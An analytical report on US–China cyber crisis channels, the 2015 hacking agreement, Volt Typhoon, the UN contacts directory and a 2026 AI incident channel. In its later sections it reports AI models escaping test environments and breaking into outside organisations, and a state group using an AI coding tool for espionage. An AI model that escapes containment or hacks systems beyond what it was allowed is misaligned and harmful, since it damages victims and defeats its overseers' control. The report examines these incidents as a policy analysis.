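Ministers met three times, in December 2015 and in June and December 2016. At the first meeting they discussed the theft of records on more than 20 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the files of government employees. The state news agency Xinhua reported that a Chinese investigation had found it to be an ordinary crime, not the work of a state. Few American officials believed this. The records were far more useful to a spy service looking for people to recruit than to a thief. State theft of the records would not have broken the September promise. The hotline opened in 2016, but neither government has described a dispute settled through it.

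### What happened to the intrusions

In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye tried to measure whether Chinese hacking had changed. The report covers 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye counted 262 network break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The data came from its investigations for clients and from the monitoring services and products it sold.

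The number of networks with active intruders fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*, a news report reposted by CyberCureMe. But the fall began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promise. FireEye gave three main reasons. Xi was bringing the armed forces' hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private business. The company's own 2013 report had publicly identified a Chinese army hacking unit. And in May 2014 the United States had charged five army officers with stealing companies' secrets.

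The agreement may still have had some effect. The steepest drop came in summer 2015, just before Xi's visit, according to a news report carried by NDTV. FireEye suggested that China might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment during the visit. American officials were also threatening sanctions at the time, so the prospect of a deal, the fear of sanctions and the wish for a smooth visit could each explain the drop.

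The figures also don't show how well China kept its promise. FireEye counted break-ins of every kind, including espionage that the promise allowed, and it could count only those it found. A group that learned to hide better would look as though it had stopped. In about the first nine months after the agreement, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One gathered files at an American technology company on navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses. Without knowing who received the files, nobody outside China could say whether taking them broke the promise.

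American prosecutors later decided that China had broken its commitment on hacking. In November 2017 they charged three men from a Chinese security company with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment, but did not accuse the Chinese government. In December 2018 they charged two men who had allegedly worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) and broken into companies that run other firms' computer systems, which gave them access to those firms' networks. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said that this violated China's commitment. In July 2020 prosecutors charged two more hackers with stealing partly for themselves and partly for the MSS.

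China denied the accusations, and no court has tested the evidence because none of these defendants has stood trial. If the prosecutors are right, the army's hackers became less active while the MSS's hackers carried on. The MSS had taken part in the dialogue that handled complaints.

### A hint in Geneva

In 2023 American officials and Microsoft disclosed a set of Chinese intrusions that Microsoft called Volt Typhoon. The hackers had broken into the networks of ports, water utilities, airports and other infrastructure, and American officials thought they were preparing to cause damage in a future war. China blamed criminals. In April 2024 two Chinese cybersecurity organisations claimed that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang called Dark Power, according to HITB's *China urges U.S. to immediately stop cyberattacks against China*.

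The two governments discussed the intrusions in Geneva that December. The Wall Street Journal's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025) reports that about a dozen people attended the half-day meeting. Nate Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, led the talks with a delegation that included people from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The Americans said that China didn't seem to understand how dangerous it was to plant hackers in civilian infrastructure, or that the United States might regard this as an act of war. They also wanted to convey that they doubted Xi and his commanders fully knew what the hackers were doing.

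Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Chinese foreign ministry, replied by linking the intrusions to American military support for Taiwan. He did not say that China was responsible. A former American official called his remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but said that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning to stay out of a war over Taiwan. SecurityWeek's headline, *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, overstates what he said, and Schneier on Security's, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, is closer.

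A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the newspaper's report "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025). He said that China had repeatedly denied the accusations over Volt Typhoon, and accused the United States of attacking Chinese infrastructure and working with Taiwan's military on hacking.

The American reading is plausible because China stood to gain from being understood that way. Hackers hidden in a port's computers can't deter the United States from defending Taiwan unless the Americans know who put them there. An ambiguous remark in private let the Americans know while leaving Beijing free to deny it in public. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the Journal that an official would probably make such an admission only on orders from the top of the government.

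But everything public about the meeting comes from Americans who spoke anonymously, and some of them heard about it afterwards. They may have read too much into a standard complaint about Taiwan. China does not seem to have offered to withdraw the hackers. The Americans spent little time on Salt Typhoon, which they considered similar to the United States' own spying. In that separate campaign, according to the Journal, hackers working for the MSS had listened to the calls of senior politicians.

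### The United Nations directory

Many governments have no bilateral line and may not know whom to call when hackers strike. The Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory is meant to help them. States first proposed such a list at the UN in 2015 and agreed to create it in 2022, according to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026). It opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. By February 2025 it had 116 states and nearly 300 contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), and UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) put the number of states above 120 by that October.

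UN officials test the directory by e-mailing everyone in it and asking for a reply within 24 hours. They ran the first test in June 2024 and held a simulation exercise in March 2025. Dominioni describes these tests but doesn't mention any use of the directory in a real incident. States can write to each other without telling the UN, so such use may have gone unnoticed.

Governments have deliberately limited what the directory does. They have not agreed on a standard form for messages, and using one would be voluntary. Some objected to adding ways to settle disputes or share information in real time, and to using the directory to pass political judgment on other states' behaviour. A proposal for an international council to decide who was responsible for an attack also got little support. A state can therefore use the directory to find the right person in another government, but that person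 has no duty to answer.

At a UN meeting in July 2026, the Pacific island states and South Korea asked members to use the directory in good faith. South Korea said nobody should use it for other purposes, according to a United Nations transcript. Perhaps some governments had already received messages they considered propaganda or a waste of time, but neither speaker gave an example. The European Union said the directory was useful when a state has no other contacts.

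Tonga's experience supports the EU's view. Its delegate told the same gathering that when hackers attacked the country's health system in 2025, existing relationships with partners brought quick help. Tonga, Australia and New Zealand later publicly named the attacker together. Vanuatu worried about having too many lines, because the same few officials must answer all of them. Its delegate said confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used", according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*.

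### Proof that gives away the source

Whichever line a government uses, the other side is likely to deny the accusation and ask for proof. An innocent government can reasonably ask for this, but a guilty one could use the proof to learn how its hackers were caught.

Some evidence comes from the victim's computers. FireEye looked at the tools hackers used, the hours they worked, the language settings in their software, the servers they rented and the kinds of data they took. The company called none of this a "smoking gun". A careful attacker can fake some of it by borrowing another group's tools or working at night to match office hours on another continent. Investigators build a case by collecting many clues over time, and the accused government can dispute each of them.

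The best evidence often comes from spying on the attacker. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in January 2018 that the Netherlands' intelligence service had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014. The service had also taken over a security camera in the corridor outside the hackers' office, so it could compare the faces of people going in with photographs of known Russian spies. The Dutch could hardly have sent Moscow a picture from that camera without revealing that they had access to it.

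A victim in this position has to weigh what a complaint might achieve against the intelligence it would lose by complaining. Suppose American spies can read the messages of an MSS hacking team and see it steal the designs of a jet engine. If the Americans quote a message to the MSS, they may win the argument, but the team will change its computers and the Americans will miss its next theft. If they send only a list of suspicious internet addresses, the MSS can reply that anyone could have rented them. American agencies face a similar choice when they write a tear line for the FSB about a terrorist plot. The hacking case is harder because the MSS would be trying to find the leak, while the FSB wants to catch the terrorist.

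Waiting can make the evidence less damaging to reveal. In July 2018, American prosecutors published an indictment of 12 GRU officers that gave their names and ranks. It also listed phrases that somebody had searched for on a server in Moscow, hours before the same phrases appeared in an online post by the hackers' invented spokesman. By then, 20 months after the election, the access that produced this evidence may already have been lost. But the evidence would have been much more useful to whoever was drafting the message of 31 October 2016.

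A government can also make a request that doesn't depend on proving who gave the orders. A CERT can ask its counterpart to disconnect a server that is attacking a hospital, which tells the attackers little because they already know the server's address. In the ransomware cases, investigators could trace many of the payments through Bitcoin's public records. The Americans also needed the FSB only to arrest some criminals, not to accept that the Russian state was guilty of anything.

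### Who answers

Who should staff a contact line depends on what the caller wants. The two governments will face the same choice when they staff the AI incident channel.

| Who runs the line | What they can most easily send | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer emergency teams | Internet addresses, samples of malware | Warn victims, help get harmful servers disconnected | Cannot order a spy service to stop |
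| Police | Names, payment records, requests for arrests | Arrest criminals | Their own government may employ the hackers |
| Diplomats | Formal complaints, threats, explanations | Take a complaint to political leaders | May know nothing about the operation |
| Intelligence services | Secret evidence, questions about operations | Stop an operation of their own | Can use the evidence to protect their hackers |

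These groups overlap more than they appear to in the table. Russia's UN mission says the country named its foreign ministry and its National Computer Incident Coordination Center as its contacts in the UN directory. The FSB created that center in 2018. A foreign technician who reports malware to Russia's emergency team is therefore also reporting it to a Russian intelligence service, and should consider what the report reveals.

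A police contact line can also lead to the agency behind the hacking. In March 2017 American prosecutors charged two FSB officers with directing criminals who stole data from at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. The officers belonged to the FSB's Center for Information Security, which was the FBI's point of contact in Moscow for computer crime. The United States had already requested the arrest of one of the criminals, Alexsey Belan, through Interpol. According to the prosecutors, when Belan returned to Russia, the officers used him to hack Yahoo instead of arresting him.

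The FSB's treatment of Belan is consistent with its arrest of the REvil suspects, because the same service could protect a hacker when he was useful and arrest others when its government wanted something from Washington. The FBI could supply a name and an address in either case, but it could not make the FSB's interests match its own.

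## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for AI incidents, but by early December neither government had said publicly who would answer it. The agreement followed more than two years of on-and-off talks. The talks began badly, partly because the two governments sent different kinds of people to the first meeting.

### Geneva, Beijing and New York

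American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

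That is an American view of the meeting. The United States had been restricting China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and a Chinese diplomat could reasonably have considered those restrictions the main AI problem between the two countries.

The two governments did not hold a second round of talks while President Biden was in office, but in November 2024 he and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader's restraint depended on the other's. The two sides had negotiated only the timing and form of the announcement.

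They see an announcement by the American company Anthropic on 7 April 2026 as the turning point for new talks. Its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and the company decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could protect their own systems, but it included no Chinese institutions and refused a request from a Chinese think tank. China now had an obvious reason to worry about American models, and Washington worried about who else might soon have a similar model.

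When President Trump met Xi in Beijing that May, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", meaning criminals and terrorists. China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan on 19 May. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by DigiChina, a Stanford University forum, specialists thought the promise of the new channels was uncertain.

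Another four months passed before the first session. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York and discussed trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

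Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on creating an incident channel. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that China's Commerce Ministry described the discussion as the first on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism".

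Using trade negotiators has some advantages. The two teams were used to dealing with each other, since this was their eighth round of consultations, and both were senior enough to avoid a repeat of Geneva. But they were also bargaining over tariffs, and a negotiator who wants a concession on farm goods might offer one on AI in return. MacCarthy and Schonander had warned against this kind of exchange in July.

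### Two announcements of one agreement

The White House announced the agreement late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The table compares the Chinese text with the American wording quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

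| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to it | Not mentioned |

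The rest of the wording is so similar that the negotiators probably agreed on a common text. Trump wants American documents to use "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". Either Xi accepted the term in conversation and his officials ignored it, or the White House overstated what he had accepted.

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than any human. Under that definition, the American text would create a channel for incidents involving systems that do not yet exist. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the difference probably has no practical effect now. It could become a nuisance if the two sides try to write a standard form for reporting incidents, or if a later American administration returns to the usual meaning.

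Neither government gave the channel much space in its announcements. AI is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese list. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs separately says that the two countries' armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The announcements do not specify which line the two sides would use if, for example, an AI-controlled military drone caused an accident.

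Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, quickly set a limit on the dialogue, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This limit makes the United States less likely to accept binding rules about when to use a telephone line, though it does not rule out the line itself.

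### What the two sides have not settled in public

The White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz writes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. According to Stan, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. That category could cover almost anything, since American officials also describe Chinese hacking and technology theft as threats to national security.

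Bessent seems to have wanted something narrower. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if something went badly wrong with its models. On the most natural reading, the government whose model went wrong would make the call. Such a call would be deconfliction, and a victim could often check it against activity on its own network.

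A complaint would come from the country that was harmed. If an AI agent broke into an American hospital and the traces led to China, the Americans would want to ask whose agent it was. There is no public indication that they could use the channel to ask this or that China would have to answer. If the Chinese government had sent the agent itself, it would also not want to report an "incident".

The two announcements do not mention theft either. Asia Times (2026) had predicted that intellectual property protection would be near the top of the agenda for Xi's visit. The negotiators may have discussed it without agreeing, or they may have left it out on purpose. China denies stealing American technology, and listing model theft in the channel's founding document would have looked like an accusation. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking had its own hotline, but neither announcement connects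 the new channel to it.

As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. The Treasury led the American side of the talks, but its officials would need help to find out what had gone wrong with a model, because most of the people who would know work at the company that built it.

The channel also has no public deadline for replies. If an American company's agent escaped from a test on a Saturday evening and got into a Chinese port's computers, the company would have to notice and tell somebody in Washington. That official would have to decide that the break-in counted as an incident and find the right number to call. The person who answered in Beijing, where it would already be Sunday morning, would then have to reach somebody who could disconnect the port. The agent could do a lot of damage in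 the meantime, so the 24-hour reply that UN officials ask for when they test their directory of contacts might be too slow.

China's record of answering urgent American calls is not encouraging. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to return his calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials may be unwilling to say anything until their leaders have decided on a position. They may also think that Americans will take more risks if they know they can call at any time. Both problems would be smaller if the caller were admitting their own mistake.

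### The November exchange

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Its purpose, he said, was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. He repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, but warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

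Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The meeting was friendly, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. The US Commerce Department had tightened those restrictions that Monday, including for Chinese companies that rent computing power in data centres abroad.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions on its own. This principle goes further than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it does not set up a way for the two governments to contact each other. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on the interview,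 does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue.

By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the promised November exchange had taken place or that the channel was working. The exchange may have happened quietly, since the September session was part of a trade meeting and the White House could count an hour of talks between the presidents as an "exchange". However, on 19 November China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, which handles tariff cuts, had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November. A separate AI session would have been at least as newsworthy, so it probably had not happened by the time of that announcement. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

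In the CNBC interview, Bessent also called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks. The United States was therefore already complaining publicly about the kind of incident the channel might have to handle.

### Competing designs

Researchers have proposed several ways to organise the dialogue, and they disagree mostly about how much the two governments should agree on before an incident.

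In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent body that would meet regularly. It would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information about them, set procedures for notifying the other side, and review each incident afterwards. A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing military channels would handle AI problems in the physical world, such as collisions between autonomous vehicles or ships.

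Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. They argue that the two countries can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

The maritime talks only partly support this. They have lasted more than a quarter of a century, but they did not prevent the collision of 2001 or help much in the hours after it. China also called off the meetings in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, and they did not resume until April 2024. An AI dialogue built the same way could stop for reasons unrelated to AI, probably when relations were bad and an alert was most likely to cause alarm. The procedures would still exist, though, and officials who had already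 met might still answer each other's calls.

MacCarthy and Schonander want more modest talks, in which technical experts from both governments would compare methods of testing models and making them safer. They would start with a short list of risks such as hacking, biological weapons and unreliable models in critical infrastructure. Neither side would offer anything in return for a change in the other's behaviour. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and any American pressure on China to stop publishing its own models. The governments might also promise to contact each other between meetings about urgent developments, an arrangement similar to the incident channel they later agreed on.

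A modest approach would leave the two sides with less to argue about, but an incident channel needs at least a few agreed terms, and best practices for testing models would not supply them. If the Americans report that a model "escaped" and their Chinese counterparts think this means somebody stole its weights, the alert could cause the misunderstanding it was supposed to prevent.

The industry analyst Paul Triolo would go further and have the governments agree on red lines for AI-enabled hacking and model theft, among other things. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this is too ambitious for now because the two sides don't trust each other enough. They are probably right about theft. Each government would have to say what it won't do, and neither wants to give up spying on the other's AI. A red line on attacking hospitals with AI agents would be easier to accept.

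Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to go further and lead to agreements that would probably constrain Chinese AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. A working incident channel might eventually help with such agreements by showing whether each side reports its failures, but it would be a mistake to delay the channel until the agreements are reached.

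In *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. The post appeared a few hours before the White House published the agreement. Either a large standing body or a small group of experts could follow this advice. The Gavrilov channel lends it some support, since the CIA and the KGB got little from the channel when they used it only for emergencies and more once they met frequently.

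According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), some former American officials say one reason to hold talks is that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses in AI. China can expect the same benefit, and both sides will know this. An honest alert about an unreleased model would reveal that the model exists, roughly what it can do, and that its developers lost control of it. An AI company might resist telling even its own government that much if it expected the details to reach Beijing. Agreeing on the minimum contents of an alert would help. The recipient needs to know which systems are in danger and how to stop the agent, but usually does not need to know how the company trained it.

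All these designs also need the right people. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior Communist Party leaders. Triolo thought that someone of that rank would help only if both sides also brought experts on hacking, AI and intelligence, and people who knew the laboratories. The officer on duty should be able to reach an expert at any hour, but does not need to be one.

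### Who could run a spy-service version

The closest equivalent to the Gavrilov channel would connect the CIA to China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). The MSS does the work of both Russia's FSB and its SVR, so an American complaint would be less likely to reach the wrong service than in Russia. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organisations to support intelligence work, so the MSS could probably get answers from a Chinese AI company.

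China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) could not answer for every Chinese hacker, because the armed forces have their own and the MSS may not know what they are doing. In many cases the MSS would also be the accused party, which would give it a motive to find out how the Americans had caught it.

The American side would be harder to organise. The National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command carry out much of the government's hacking, the FBI investigates intrusions and theft inside the United States, and private companies hold the records of what their models have done. A CIA officer who received a question from China about an escaped AI agent would therefore have to ask several other organisations before replying, and the company involved might want legal advice before answering.

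The FBI and China's police could also serve as a channel, since law enforcement agencies in the two countries already work together on drug cases. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the two countries recently solved several cases together and caught dozens of suspects. Similar cooperation could work well against criminals who steal a model's weights or use an AI agent to rob a bank, but it would be much less useful if the thief worked for China's Ministry of State Security (MSS).

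A third option is to put intelligence officers on the delegations to the AI dialogue, as the Americans did when they discussed hacking in Geneva in December 2024. This would need no new institution, but an officer who might admit something to one counterpart would be unlikely to do so with a dozen people listening.

### What is known about the CIA's Chinese contacts

The CIA has dealt with Chinese officials since the 1970s. The Chinese knew James Lilley was a CIA officer when he went to the new American liaison office in Beijing in 1973. He left the following year after an American newspaper columnist exposed him publicly.

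The best-known cooperation began around 1980, when the two countries set up listening stations in Xinjiang, in China's far west, to follow Soviet missile tests. The United States had lost the stations it used for this in the Iranian revolution, and China, which also feared the Soviet Union, had suitable territory for new ones. Americans supplied the equipment and trained the Chinese technicians who ran it, and both governments received the data. Stansfield Turner, then the CIA's director, travelled secretly to Beijing with Robert Gates at the end of 1980. The New York Times revealed the stations in 1981.

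In late June 1989, The Washington Post reported that intelligence ties between the two countries were continuing, even after the Chinese army had killed protesters in Beijing and Washington had imposed sanctions. But the two countries were cooperating against a common enemy. The technicians in Xinjiang were monitoring Soviet missiles, so neither side had to trust the other's account of its own conduct. A dispute over a stolen American AI model would require that trust.

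By 2010 the two countries' intelligence services were actively working against each other. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned a large number of the CIA's agents there over the next two years. There is no public account of the CIA asking the MSS what had happened to any of them. Asking would have carried the same risk as asking the KGB about a missing agent in the Ames years.

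William Burns went to Beijing in May 2023, three months after the balloon dispute, and the Financial Times reported the trip in early June. An American official said Burns had met his Chinese counterparts and stressed the importance of keeping intelligence channels open. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had postponed his visit because of the balloon and did not go until June, so this was another case of a president sending the spy chief first. Early in 2024, Burns wrote in Foreign Affairs that the CIA was quietly strengthening its channels with counterparts in Beijing to help avoid misunderstandings and accidental clashes.

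Burns's words are decent evidence that some kind of channel existed, but they leave unclear whether it was a telephone line, a series of visits or a named officer at each end, and whether it survived the 2025 change of administration. The only public account of what he discussed in Beijing is a sentence or two from the American side.

The public record of American contacts with Russian intelligence is far richer than that of contacts with Chinese intelligence. It includes named witnesses from both the American and Russian services and a published American note of a conversation with the KGB's chairman. The head of the SVR still comments on his American contacts. There is no published example of an American or Chinese service asking the other about a missing officer or a suspicious operation and getting a reply.

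This may partly reflect better secrecy. The Gavrilov channel stayed out of the newspapers until 1997, and the MSS, unlike the KGB, doesn't have many retired generals who give interviews to American reporters. So the CIA and the MSS may have a working routine that outsiders know nothing about. Anyone proposing to use it for AI disputes would first have to learn whether it exists from the few people in Washington and Beijing who know.

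## Could spy services settle disputes over AI intrusions and model theft?

If the CIA and the MSS have a working routine, or could build one, its usefulness would depend on what had gone wrong. When a laboratory's test agent accidentally enters a foreign network, the laboratory and the network's owner want much the same thing, which is to get it out. A laboratory whose weights have been stolen wants them back, but returning them may not undo the theft because copies could remain.

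AI disputes fall into roughly four kinds: intrusions that nobody ordered, break-ins by state hackers who use AI, theft of model weights or other trade secrets, and large-scale distillation.

### AI intrusions that nobody ordered

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had announced the break-in a week earlier without knowing who was behind it. One of Hugging Face's founders said the company had suspected a leading laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated.

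The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that its models had broken into three outside organisations, none of which had noticed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). The earliest break-in happened in April. Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July and told the victims on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders can't tell which countries they were in.

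Chinese models may cause the same trouble. In August the American company Frontier Security said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had broken out of a British government testing environment (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026). The British institute disputes this account.

### State hackers who use AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. That November, it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence" in its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important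 decisions in each campaign. The AI also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) points out that Anthropic did not disclose how it had identified the hackers. The day after the announcement, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics but called the accusation groundless and unsupported by evidence, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025).

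### Stolen weights and trade secrets

In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The stolen files described the chips and software in Google's data centres but did not contain model weights.

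Model weights have leaked without any state's help. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Meta asked websites to remove them but could do nothing about the copies people already had.

No government has been publicly shown to have stolen the weights of a leading model. This is only weak evidence that none has, because such copying is easy to miss and a company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet.

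### Distillation

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai notes that Anthropic presented this as a threat to national security and used the announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

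In April, the US State Department told its diplomats around the world to warn other governments about Chinese distillation, and sent its embassy in Beijing a separate formal complaint to deliver, according to *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless. DeepSeek had said earlier that it trained its V3 model on material from the web and had not intentionally used data generated by OpenAI's models.

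The dispute intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios of the White House accused the company of copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable model. China's Commerce Ministry replied that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for copying to be plausible, and that American companies also distilled Chinese models. Its statement is available in English as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

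On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The six were the original three plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies specified which American models each company had used and how it had disguised its requests.

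The Commerce Ministry answered the next day that the charge had no basis in fact or law (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It called distillation a normal practice and complained that American companies write unfair geographic restrictions into their user agreements. It offered to discuss AI problems through the dialogue the two presidents had agreed on, but also threatened "resolute countermeasures", as quoted by the Associated Press (2026). Seventeen days later the two governments announced the AI incident channel without mentioning distillation.

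### Five conditions

The history of contacts between rival services suggests five conditions that make a message likely to do some good.

For a channel between spy services to help, both sides should want the incident contained. The FSB acted on American tips about planned bombings in St Petersburg because it wanted to prevent them, but warnings gave Russia no reason to stop its own election interference.

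The sender also needs evidence it can show without losing a source, and the receiver has to control whoever is causing the harm. In 2016 John Brennan complained to Alexander Bortnikov of the FSB about military hackers whom Bortnikov did not command.

Some harm must still be preventable, as it was when William Burns called about the incendiary parcels. Finally, an accused service should be likely to be caught if it lies, because otherwise it loses nothing by lying.

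The table applies these conditions to a complaint from the side that has suffered the harm.

| Condition | Intrusion nobody ordered | State hackers using AI | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides want it contained | Usually | No, unless the agent exceeds its orders | No, if a state has the copy | No, they disagree about whether it is wrong |
| Sender can show evidence safely | Mostly | Partly | Rarely | Mostly |
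| Receiver controls the actor | Through the developer | Yes, if its own service sent the hackers | Perhaps, but not every copy | Through the companies |
| Harm can still be limited | Yes, if somebody acts quickly | Partly | Hardly | Yes, for future requests |
| A lie would come out | Probably | Seldom | Very unlikely | About the copying, perhaps; about the state's role, seldom |

These conditions come from a small number of cases, nearly all between Americans and Russians. Failing to meet even one can prevent a settlement, however well the others are met. For example, an accused government that wants to keep what it has taken won't give it back, even if the evidence is excellent and it fully controls the thief.

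#### Why the unordered intrusion fits best

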